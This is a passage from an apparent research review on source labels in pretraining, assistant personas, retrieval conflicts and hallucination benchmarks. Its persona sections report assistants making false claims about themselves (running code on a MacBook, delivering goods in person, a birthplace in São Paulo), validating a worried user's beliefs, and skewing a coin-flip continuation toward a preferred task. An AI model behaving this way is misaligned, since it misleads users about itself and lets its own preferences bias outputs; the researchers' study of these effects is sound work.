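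Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tried to repeat the result with models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Their version of MeCo averaged 46.7% on nine tests, the same as ordinary training. But when they used full web addresses and mixed in unlabelled documents throughout training, the average rose to 47.8%, and the model matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. They suggest that MeCo may have shown no gain because their training text, model and testing software differed from those in the original study.

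### What the model gets from a label

Gao and colleagues tested whether the name in the address matters by replacing each address with a random string, the same one for every document from a site. The average stayed at 56.7%. The label evidently doesn't need to contain a meaningful name such as "wikipedia", as long as it shows which documents belong together.

A site's reliability may still matter. A model can learn from the documents themselves which strings label pages that agree with other texts. In the experiments on implicit meta-learning, the tags were also random strings, and models still learned to discount an unreliable source. Gao and colleagues leave open whether labels make a model learn more from useful sources or just help it organise what it reads. Real names do matter if somebody later wants to steer the model with an address it has never seen, because a random string for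 a new site would give it no information about that site.

Labels work less well when they are broader or cover fewer documents. Cutting the address down to its ending, such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2%. Labelling only the most common sites, which supply 65% of the documents, gave 56.3%, so the model also benefits from the addresses of small sites.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared other kinds of label in the same setup as *URLs Help, Topics Guide*.

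| Label before each document | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Educational quality, in three levels | 46.6% |
| Educational quality, in steps of a tenth | 47.3% |
| One of 576 combinations of topic and format | 46.7% |
| Free description of topic and format | 47.3% |
| Five new tokens with no content | 47.1% |

Only the finer labels helped, and combining them did not combine their benefits. A model trained with both the web address and the finer quality score learned faster at first but finished at about the same level as a model trained the ordinary way.

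Some of the benefit of a label may come from giving the network a place to store information about a text's quality, rather than from identifying the source. The five tokens in the last row of the table are the same for every document, so they carry no information about its source, yet the average rose by 0.4 points. Fan and colleagues found that the network had learned to use these tokens to hold information about quality.

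Lower training loss is also weak evidence that labels improve learning. The address "en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata" contains the article's title, so a model given this label can predict some of the words that follow by copying. When Gao and colleagues tested models on new text without labels, labelled training did not improve perplexity (13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training).

Labels may help with one suspected cause of incoherence, the packing of unrelated documents into one stream. Gao and colleagues normally blocked attention between documents in the same stream. When they allowed it, the average test score fell from 55.7% to 55.0% with ordinary training but only from 56.7% to 56.6% with labelled training. A web address at the top of each document could make it easier for the model to ignore the previous document. The difference is small, though, and none of these experiments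 tested whether the models' own writing kept to one speaker or one set of conventions.

### Labels and short prompts

A source label gives a model information it would otherwise have to infer from the text. This makes training easier, but the model gets less practice at making that inference. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that this can cause problems.

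All the training text came from artificial grammars, which stood in for sources. Each sequence started as a single symbol, and in each of five rounds, rules replaced every symbol with two or three others. Each round had two alternative sets of rules, which made 32 grammars. A full label listed the set used in every round, while shorter labels listed only the first or the first three. Half of the training sequences carried a label.

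After training, the researchers gave each model the opening of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the model completed it correctly. The table gives the share of valid completions.

| Choices listed in the label | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
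| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Models trained with detailed labels could not continue a five-token prompt. When the prompt had 25 tokens or more, models trained with labels did about as well as those trained without them, or slightly better.

The explanation follows from the mixture formula, with grammars in place of sources. To continue an unlabelled sequence, a model has to infer which grammar produced it and know how that grammar continues. On a labelled sequence, it can read the grammar from the label, so it practises continuing the sequence but not inferring the grammar. A long prompt, unlike a short one, makes the grammar clear enough that even a model with little practice can identify it and benefit from knowing each grammar better.

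Probes of the networks' internal states support this account. After five tokens, a simple classifier could identify the grammar better than chance from the model trained without labels, but not from the models trained with three or five choices in the label. This gap had largely closed by 50 to 100 tokens.

The collapse in accuracy to zero is harder to explain. All four models had nearly the same loss on unlabelled text at every position checked. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that worse inference of the grammar and better prediction within each grammar cancel out, but it would be odd for them to cancel so exactly at each position. A model that gave valid continuations almost no probability would also have had a visibly higher loss. Perhaps the software always took the most likely token, which can turn a small error in the probabilities into the same wrong choice every time. If so, the models'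 probabilities were much less damaged than their accuracy suggests.

The validity check also accepts a sequence that uses both sets of rules from the same round, which no single grammar would produce. The experiment therefore measures whether the output is well formed, so a model could pass while switching between sources.

There are signs of the same pattern on real text, but without the collapse. When Fan and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, the model trained with full addresses led the ordinary one by 1.1 points. With no examples, the lead shrank to 0.2 points, so shorter prompts removed most of the benefit but did no measurable harm. The collapse may be missing because a sentence of English reveals more about its source than five symbols from an artificial grammar, and because the ordinary model also infers the source poorly from a short question.

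This matters because many questions to a chatbot are short, and "first floor" errors arise when the prompt has few clues. Labelled training could help a model with long documents while leaving it no better, or slightly worse, at inferring what a short question refers to. MeCo leaves only a tenth of the text unlabelled, compared with half in the grammar experiment, so its models are trained less on inferring the source. That training comes at the end, though, which may make up for some of the difference.

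### TruthfulQA scores go both ways

If labels let a model distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones, it should repeat fewer popular misconceptions. Li, Cai and Shen (2026) claim in *KoCo* that this happens. They replace the web address with three labels: the document's source (such as academic, media, community or personal), its type of content (such as reference, news, opinion or fiction), and how long its information stays valid (from "ephemeral" for share prices to "evergreen" for mathematics). Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, chose the labels based on each page and its address. Its choices matched those of larger commercial models in 76 to 83% of cases, depending on the type of label.

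In their main experiment, the researchers trained a finished MeCo model on 8 billion more tokens. With the new labels, its average score on ten tests rose from 52.4% to 53.5%, while the same amount of ordinary training lowered it to 51.6%. The model's TruthfulQA score hardly changed, going from 36.3% to 36.6% when the researchers tested it without a label.

They also trained small models from scratch with and without source labels. Together with Gao and colleagues' experiments, this gives nine direct comparisons on TruthfulQA, all with unlabelled prompts.

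| Method | Parameters | Training text | Ordinary training | Labelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeCo | 600 million | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| MeCo | 1.6 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| MeCo | 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb, 160 billion tokens | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| MeCo | 1.6 billion | C4, 160 billion tokens | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| MeCo | 3 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 38.1% | 36.4% |
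| MeCo | 8 billion | DCLM, 80 billion tokens | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| KoCo | 300 million | DCLM, 8 billion tokens | 43.4% | 48.3% |
| KoCo | 300 million | DCLM, 24 billion tokens | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| KoCo | 600 million | DCLM, 8 billion tokens | 49.6% | 43.5% |

The score rose in four comparisons and fell in five. The rise at 1.6 billion parameters appeared with all three collections of text, so it may be real for that size. The large gain on C4, the least filtered of the three, fits the idea that labels make up for poor filtering. But the rise disappeared in the larger models, which are closer to those people use. Even at 1.6 billion parameters, it depended on details that shouldn't matter much. Using full addresses instead of site names left the average unchanged but gave only 35.6% on TruthfulQA.

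TruthfulQA scores are also hard to interpret for models this small, because a model can score well by knowing little. Gao and colleagues' ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1% after a tenth of its training and 35.2% at the end, as it learned more of what people write. The model trained only on labelled text did worst overall on the ten tests but scored 41.0% on TruthfulQA, higher than the finished MeCo model. Knowing less is a less likely explanation for MeCo's rise from 35.2% to 38.5%, because its average on the other tests rose too. However, stricter selection or more text produced most of the same rise without labels.

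### Choosing the label at the time of use

Labels could still reduce errors by letting a user put the label of a reliable source before a question, once the model has learned what kind of text follows each label.

Gao and colleagues tested the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model with the addresses of two real sites. 4chan is an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster is a trivia site. They gave the model no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 53.6% when 4chan's address came before the question, 54.7% with no address and 60.9% with Fact Monster's. The ranking was the same on three tests of science knowledge, with gaps of 4 to 5 points between the scores for the two sites.

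The 7.3-point gap on CommonsenseQA is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, since the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, but its meaning is less clear. Nearly all of the gap comes from the trivia site's address raising the score, while 4chan's address lowers it very little. A trivia site's address suggests that a quiz question with a short answer will follow, which could raise the score even if the model had not learned which site is more accurate. In a separate test, the same model scored 63.8% with five worked examples and no label, so worked examples may serve the same purpose as the address, and more effectively.

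On TruthfulQA, Gao and colleagues used an invented address, www.factcheckfun.com, as a prefix. It raised the MeCo model's score from 38.5% to 40.1% and the ordinary model's from 35.2% to 37.1%, although the ordinary model had not been trained on labelled documents. Labelled training therefore did not increase the prefix's effect in this test. Ordinary web text contains addresses, so a model can learn something about them without labels. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on a MeCo model, the prefix lowered its score slightly, from 36.3% to 36.1%.

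The KoCo labels seem to work better. The next table gives the TruthfulQA scores of the main KoCo model with different prefixes.

| Source in the prefix | Content | Stability | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (x.com) | Opinion | Ephemeral | 34.8% |
| Community (4chan.org) | Opinion | Ephemeral | 35.1% |
| Community (reddit.com) | Discussion | Ephemeral | 35.4% |
| No prefix | – | – | 36.6% |
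| Academic (official documents) | Instructional | Long-term | 37.9% |
| Publication (official FAQ) | Instructional | Long-term | 40.4% |

The order is what the persona hypothesis predicts, and Li and colleagues conclude that users can suppress unreliable output by naming a trustworthy source. The sizes of the differences need some care. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of a score p is at most

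$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{817}} \approx 1.7 \text{ percentage points for } p = 0.37$$

The scores with the three social-media prefixes and the academic prefix are all within about one standard error of the score without a prefix. Only the FAQ prefix gives a noticeably different score, 3.8 points higher than without a prefix.

Comparing single standard errors is too crude to settle whether the gain is real, because the same model answered the same questions each time. The significance of the gain depends on how many questions changed between right and wrong. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a rise of 3.8 points is a net gain of 31 questions. If the prefix changed the result on 100 questions, the gain would be about three standard errors from zero (31/√100), which is hard to attribute to chance. If it changed 300, the gain would be less than two standard errors from zero. Li and colleagues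 give only the totals, so the number of changed questions is unknown. If they tried several reliable-sounding prefixes and kept the best, the true effect would also be smaller than the measured one.

Even a solid difference between the Reddit and FAQ prefixes wouldn't show that reliability was the cause, because the source, content and stability given in the label all change at once. An FAQ also consists of questions with direct answers, as TruthfulQA does. A better experiment would compare an official FAQ with an unreliable one, such as a conspiracy site's, and keep the other parts of the label the same.

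A document's text soon influences the model's predictions more than its label does. When Li and colleagues put a random label before unseen documents, perplexity was only 3% higher than with the correct one (6.04 compared with 5.87). This fits Bayes' rule, since the label is one clue among hundreds once a document is under way. The label should therefore matter most for a short question, and its effect should fade over a long answer.

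### A stronger label can produce more false text

A user can exaggerate a label's influence. Fan and colleagues compute the probability of each next token with and without the label and combine the two:

$$p_{\text{guided}} \;\propto\; p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) \times \left(\frac{p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, \text{label})}{p(\text{next} \mid \text{text})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The label has no effect at γ = 0, its ordinary effect at γ = 1, and an exaggerated effect above 1. For example, if the probability that "first floor" means the floor above street level is 0.3 without a label and 0.9 with a British label, it becomes 0.995 at γ = 2.

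That would be useful for keeping to one convention, but Fan and colleagues' examples show that a label that doesn't suit the question can distort the answer. They labelled the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" as a personal blog about fashion and beauty. At γ = 2 the model continued "of his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 it gave his jewellery as the reason. With the label switched off, the same model still produced a false account, in which Caesar fled to Greece to escape the Roman legions.

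A respectable label can have a similar effect. Given the web address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, followed by "Paris is known for", a model credited the city with the discovery of insulin, which happened in Toronto, and of X-rays, which happened in Würzburg. The label led the model to write about medical achievements, and the model fabricated claims about Paris to fit the genre, even though the label named a reliable source.

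Such examples can't show how often this happens. Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts. For models trained with labels, the exaggerated label raised the average rating in every case, such as from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10 for health articles. But the rating combined correctness with coherence, relevance and reasonableness, so a more specialised answer could score higher without being more accurate.

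### Answers that depend on the country

Labels should help most with questions whose answers depend on the place, because the training text already contains the right answer and the model only has to select it. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) built LocalNewsQA to test this. Its 18,700 multiple-choice questions cover 17 countries and are all in English, which avoids the main weakness of XLQA, its use of the question's language as a proxy for place.

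Most of the questions name the country. The other 1,700 leave it out, as in "Which agency releases census numbers?", though the right answer depends on the country. The researchers found the answers to each of these for two countries, then asked the model the question twice, giving a different country each time in a separate part of the prompt. A pair counts as a switch if the model scores the correct answer for the given country above the other country's answer both times. This is a fairly lenient standard, because another wrong option may still score higher than either. Three people checked 50 of these questions and approved 46 by majority vote.

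Mukherjee and colleagues then trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of news. They trained one version with the web address, country and continent before each article, and the other on the same articles without them. The table shows how often each version switched.

| | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No country in the prompt, either kind of training | 0% | 0% |
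| Country in the prompt, ordinary training | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| Country in the prompt, labelled training | 7.8% | 24.1% |

The zeros hold by definition, because the two prompts are identical without a country. The informative comparison is between the last two rows. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained without labels switched answers on 21.4% of the pairs when the prompt gave the country, which is 89% of the labelled model's rate. At 1 billion parameters, the share is 78%. Most of the switching came from giving the country in the prompt, and labelled training added 1.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion.

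Both gains are about twice as large as expected from the choice of questions alone, but each comes from a single pair of trained models. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the advantage grew with model size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters without labels raised switching by 15 points, far more than labelling did. Even the best model failed to switch on three-quarters of the pairs.

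The researchers also measured ordinary accuracy, but for this they compared a model that had labels in training and the country in the prompt with a model that had neither. The first model's share of right answers to the ambiguous questions was 6.7 points higher at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 points higher at 3 billion. These figures don't isolate the effect of labelled training, because the prompt changed as well. Part of the gain may also come from questions where the model doesn't switch but gives the same answer for both countries, and that answer happens to be right for the one that counts. Accuracy on questions that named the country rose too, though by less.

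Labelling articles with just their web address gave most of the improvement in predicting unseen news that all three labels gave together. An ending such as ".au" or ".in" often indicates the country, and the rest of the address identifies the newspaper. But when the researchers left a continent out of the training articles, the models predicted its news worse, with or without labels. A label helps a model sort the facts it has read, but can't supply missing ones, such as details of an Indian census office that no article mentioned.

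This experiment comes closest to testing the error that mixing is supposed to cause, and the result is encouraging but modest. Most of the benefit required no change to pretraining, which suggests an easier remedy.

### Rare facts and the naming of sources

None of these researchers measured fabrication. Most of their tests offer fixed answers or score the probability of existing text, and neither method can detect an invented birthday. GPT-4o did rate freely written text partly for correctness, but its combined ratings don't show how many details the models invented. There are reasons to expect labels to have little effect on fabrication. In the careful biographer's corpus, every entry would carry the same label, so the label would add no information, and the model would still give a wrong date for every new name. On the open web, a label that means "encyclopedia" could even increase fabrication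 by leading the model to include a date that a forum post would have left out.

Labels might reduce errors indirectly, by leaving more of the model's capacity for facts. Gao and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies mixed with unrelated text. The models could recall more of the biographies when a special token preceded them. If web addresses had the same effect on real biographies, a model would recall more birthdays correctly and make up fewer. But the experiment used only two kinds of text, one worth remembering and one not, and a web crawl doesn't divide so clearly.

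Labels can also make claims checkable. In what they call source-aware training, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues (2024) put an identifier after each document instead of before it, in a short stage following pretraining. The model learns to produce the identifier, so it can cite the training document behind an answer. A reader could look up the citation and notice a false claim, even if the model made just as many as before. However, the model also generates the citation, and a model that invents article titles might invent identifiers too. Placing the address last barely improved the model in Fan and colleagues' tests, where the average rose from 46.7% to 46.8%.

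The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 2 billion. Frontier models are far larger and train on far more text. They may already infer a page's source so well that a label adds little, or they may use labels better than small models do. Switching rose as models grew from 1 to 3 billion parameters, which weakly suggests the latter. To find out whether labels reduce fabrication, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with page addresses in its training text and one without, ask both to state obscure facts in their own words, and count wrong answers separately from refusals.

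## Do assistant training and context given at the time of use reduce the errors?

Filtering or labelling the pretraining text requires training a new model, which few organisations can afford. Changing how an existing model behaves is much cheaper. The developer can post-train it, and anyone who writes a prompt can add a country, a date or a whole document. Post-training gives the model a fairly steady default speaker. Supplied documents provide facts the model lacks, though the documents may contradict one another. The most direct way to reduce fabrication is to train the model to decline some questions, but it will then also decline some that it would have answered correctly.

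### One speaker out of many

A base model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone who writes on the web. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training picks out and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. The essay comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credits the general idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and Shanahan et al.

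On this account, every training example is evidence about the character. If x is a prompt and y is the reply that the developer rewards, the strictest version of the idea is

$$P(s \mid x, y) \propto P(s \mid x) \times P(y \mid x, s)$$

where s is a possible speaker. Training raises the probability of speakers who would have given that reply. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong, but it makes sense of some odd results. In one experiment they describe, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Suppose the model at first gives a 19th-century speaker a probability of 1%, and an archaic name is 50 times as likely from such a speaker. One example then raises the probability to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. (These numbers are invented.) Old bird names and the old number of states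 seem to belong to one bundle of habits, which is what the "first floor" example assumed about "lift" and the numbering of floors.

The choice of speaker can itself produce hallucinations. Most of the writers in the pool are human, and the Assistant inherits some claims that could be true if a person wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

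There is good evidence that post-training builds on characters the model already has. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions in a model's internal state that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished assistant. But a model doesn't necessarily use a character it has learned. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) included text about an intended persona from the start of pretraining. When pretraining ended, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

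The persona account is hard to refute, though, because one can count human-like behaviour as support for it and strange behaviour as a badly executed portrayal. For example, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then corrected itself and said yes, which people seldom do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a character and had conflicting expectations of him: that he is knowledgeable, and that he says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

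One of Marks and colleagues' own tests fits the theory less well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. The model had to continue the user's text, so it wasn't writing as the Assistant. It gave a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The base model mostly gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had evidently changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains.

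Another objection comes from an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist, described in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that developers never defined the assistant's character coherently, so the model has to fill the gaps from pretraining text and assorted example replies. A model could then portray the assistant faithfully and still answer inconsistently, because nobody has settled what the assistant would say.

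### How steady is the default speaker?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to measure how close a model is to its default character at any moment. They worked with three open assistant models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, under several different instructions. The researchers averaged the model's internal state over the answers in each role, and did the same for answers without a role. The Assistant Axis is the difference

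$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is an average internal state. Consultants and reviewers lie towards the Assistant end, and bards and ghosts towards the other. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, which again suggests that the Assistant grew out of human characters in the pretraining text.

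Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The assistants stayed near their default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. So a model's position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, and much less on gradual drift.

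How far a model moves from its default Assistant persona can affect how truthful it is. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its internal state away from the Assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In a long conversation about machine consciousness, Qwen hedged at first, but by the end it assured the user, whose family was worried, that the user was not losing touch with reality.

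To hold a model near its default, Lu and colleagues set a floor under its position on the axis. At several layers of the network, software replaces the internal state h with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the floor. A state above the floor stays as it is, and one below it moves up to the floor. In Qwen and Llama this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious role, without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. In a replay of the conversation about consciousness, Qwen went back to hedging. Lu and colleagues did not count factual errors, so the effect on hallucination in general is unknown. None of the three models was at the frontier, and the users were simulated. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis, but only as a measuring scale, not as the one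 true direction of the Assistant.

Real coding conversations give less reassuring results. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 long sessions collected from people working with the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex. The researchers copied a session at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. Another model rated how closely the answer kept to the usual assistant manner, on a scale from 0 to 3. For comparison, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

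In 17 of 23 models, the real session lowered the rating by at least 0.30 points. A model that said it had no preferences after the filler might choose Python after the real session and explain why. The change often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Unrelated and shuffled sessions had a similar effect, so the model was probably reacting to the kind of text in its prompt rather than to a particular shared history. A short reminder of the assistant's role restored the usual manner, but control experiments suggest that other brief interruptions may have much the same effect.

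Lu and colleagues measured models while they answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked them personal questions after coding, so both results can be right. Together they show that the default speaker depends on context even without deliberate manipulation. But a stated liking for Python is hard to call false. The drift in *ContextEcho* is a change of register, which this report classes as incoherence between outputs. It does not establish that a model's facts drift to the same extent.

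### Asking for a speaker from somewhere else

A model that speaks in a consistent voice still has default cultural values. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) placed the answers of five open models on a map drawn from international surveys of values. When the prompt named no country, the answers of all five fell within a small region of the map, far from many countries.

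The simplest remedy is cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as someone from a given country. Yan Tao and colleagues tested it on GPT models in 2024, and later work mostly confirms that it helps. It moved all five open models closer to the countries named, although gaps remained. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), seven of eight models came closer overall to the six countries tested. The United States matched best both before and after prompting, and its total distance still fell by 13%. The models did significantly worse than expected for France.

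The language of the prompt matters too. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) tested prompts for the United States and China. Naming the country reduced the total distance by 18.7% in English but by only 4.9% in Simplified Chinese. Most of the English gain came from prompts that named China. A likely reason is that a question in Chinese already suggests a Chinese speaker, so naming the country adds little.

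These studies measure distance from a national average, which is a poor guide to how well a model portrays a country's people. Suppose that people's answers to a question range from 1 to 10 and average 7. A model that answers 7 for every citizen has a distance of zero, even though its answers show no disagreement. The wording of a prompt can encourage this. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), a study of the trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity, uses a prompt that describes a person's age, class and country, then instructs the model to convince readers that the answer came from such a person. Predictable answers are the most convincing, so the instruction encourages stereotypes.

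Assistants have exaggerated the differences between rich and poor writers when told a writer's class. UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки* summarises a Nature report on researchers who retested 50 known habits of language models on 20 models released since mid-2024. One stereotype, the tendency to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often, had lasted more than three years.

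For facts, naming a place is safer, because a question like "Which storey is the first floor in London?" has a right answer that averaging across the country doesn't distort. The country named in the prompt also accounted for most of the effect in Mukherjee and colleagues' news experiment. But naming a place helps only if the model has learned the local fact.

### Documents in the prompt

Retrieval supplies facts the model hasn't learned. Software searches the web or a private collection and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. The prompt can then include a birthday that appeared only once in the pretraining text, or not at all.

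The prompt now contains a small pool of sources, and the model again has to combine them. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search for the recommended intake of vitamin D, which may return a 2010 guideline of 400 units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800. A system that pastes both into the prompt may produce an inconsistent answer without mentioning the conflict. Both guidelines could come from reliable websites, since the older one may have been right when it was published.

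Documents can also conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. The model may then ignore a correct document and repeat outdated information, or abandon a correct answer because an incorrect document contradicts it. Making the model follow its documents more closely reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Suppose that the retrieved document is right on 90% of questions and the model's memory on 60%, independently. Always following the document corrects a wrong memory on 36% of questions (0.4 × 0.9) and replaces a right one with a wrong answer on 6% (0.6 × 0.1). If the documents were right only 60% of the time, the gains and losses would be equal, at 24% each. A fair test therefore needs both correct and incorrect documents, because a model that always follows its documents would get a perfect score if they were all correct.

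One response is to tell the model how far to trust each document. In 2024 Ruotong Pan and colleagues proposed credibility-aware generation, which trains the model to take into account a credibility rating attached to each retrieved document. This is source labelling again, applied when the model is used. It depends on somebody assigning the right ratings. *ConflictRAG* estimates them with a formula and reports a 7.1% advantage over hand-written rules.

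*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) acts a step earlier, when the software chooses documents. It computes

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity to the question} \times \text{reliability of the source type}$$

Suppose a forum post matches the question at 0.9 and an encyclopedia article at 0.8, and their reliability values are 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers gives the post 0.45 and the article 0.72, so the article ranks first. The paper claims resistance to planted falsehoods only for cases where the source type shows that the document is unreliable. An April Fool's story on a site classed as news would keep its high reliability value. A single reliability value also doesn't resolve the vitamin D example, which depends on the date, or the question about the Twin Towers, which depends on the place.

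Chatbots in ordinary use still make errors of this kind. The British fact-checker Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation. But on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots also gave different answers on different days when asked what year England last won a major football trophy, sometimes correctly saying 2025 and sometimes saying 2022.

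One of Gemini's mistakes came from a faulty calculation, not from ignoring a document or trusting a bad one. When asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, so its answer wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. Gemini must have had recent figures to do this, and a better source would have helped only if it stated the answer outright.

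### Learning to say "I don't know"

When neither memory nor a document supplies the answer, the model can decline. A developer can teach this by asking the model many questions, checking its answers, and training it to reply "I don't know" to the questions it tends to get wrong. Users will ask questions that weren't in the training, so the model must learn to decline based on some internal sign that it lacks the fact.

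To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of another 40.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Decline the 40 hard questions | 57 | 3 | 40 |
| Decline 40 questions at random | 39 | 21 | 40 |

Declining the hard questions avoids 32 errors but loses 8 right answers. Declining at random leaves the accuracy of the remaining answers unchanged, so the benefit of the training depends on how well the model can detect which questions it is likely to get wrong. Models can do this to some extent, which is why filtering a model's own biographies with a probe worked better than filtering them at random.

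Declining to answer won't remove a misconception that the model has learned from thousands of pages, because the model may have no internal sign that it lacks the right answer. Declining is also the wrong response to a question about the "first floor", which means different floors in different countries. The model should ask which country the user means.

Marks and colleagues warn against training a model to claim ignorance of its confidential instructions, because the false claim is evidence of a character who lies. They would have the model say that it can't reveal them. By the same reasoning, training a model to say "I don't know" about facts it can recall may also make it less honest elsewhere. This is a prediction of the persona account, and a direct test would be useful.

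### How often do current models hallucinate?

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall that allows models to decline. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, the questions cover business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. Its hallucination rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

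This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which differs greatly from the share among all questions. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If partly right answers count as zero in the main score, we can use these definitions and the published scores to estimate what three leading models did.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Main score |
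|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under half | 2–4% | about half or more | 4% | 46 or less |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers of any model, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon scores higher than Fable if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. Kalai and colleagues' proposal implies a nine-point penalty for a confidence threshold of 90%, and with that penalty Carbon would score about 18 and Fable about −130.

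The model with the lowest hallucination rate isn't necessarily the most useful. Argon has the lowest rate, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, since its main score is not among the top three. Argon may also know less than Carbon, so caution may not explain the whole difference. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. A model can reach such a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, which fits the main score but not the hallucination rate.

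These figures overstate the errors in everyday use, because the questions are hard and the new version leaves out ones that had become too easy. They also measure recall, so they don't apply to an assistant that can search for the answer.

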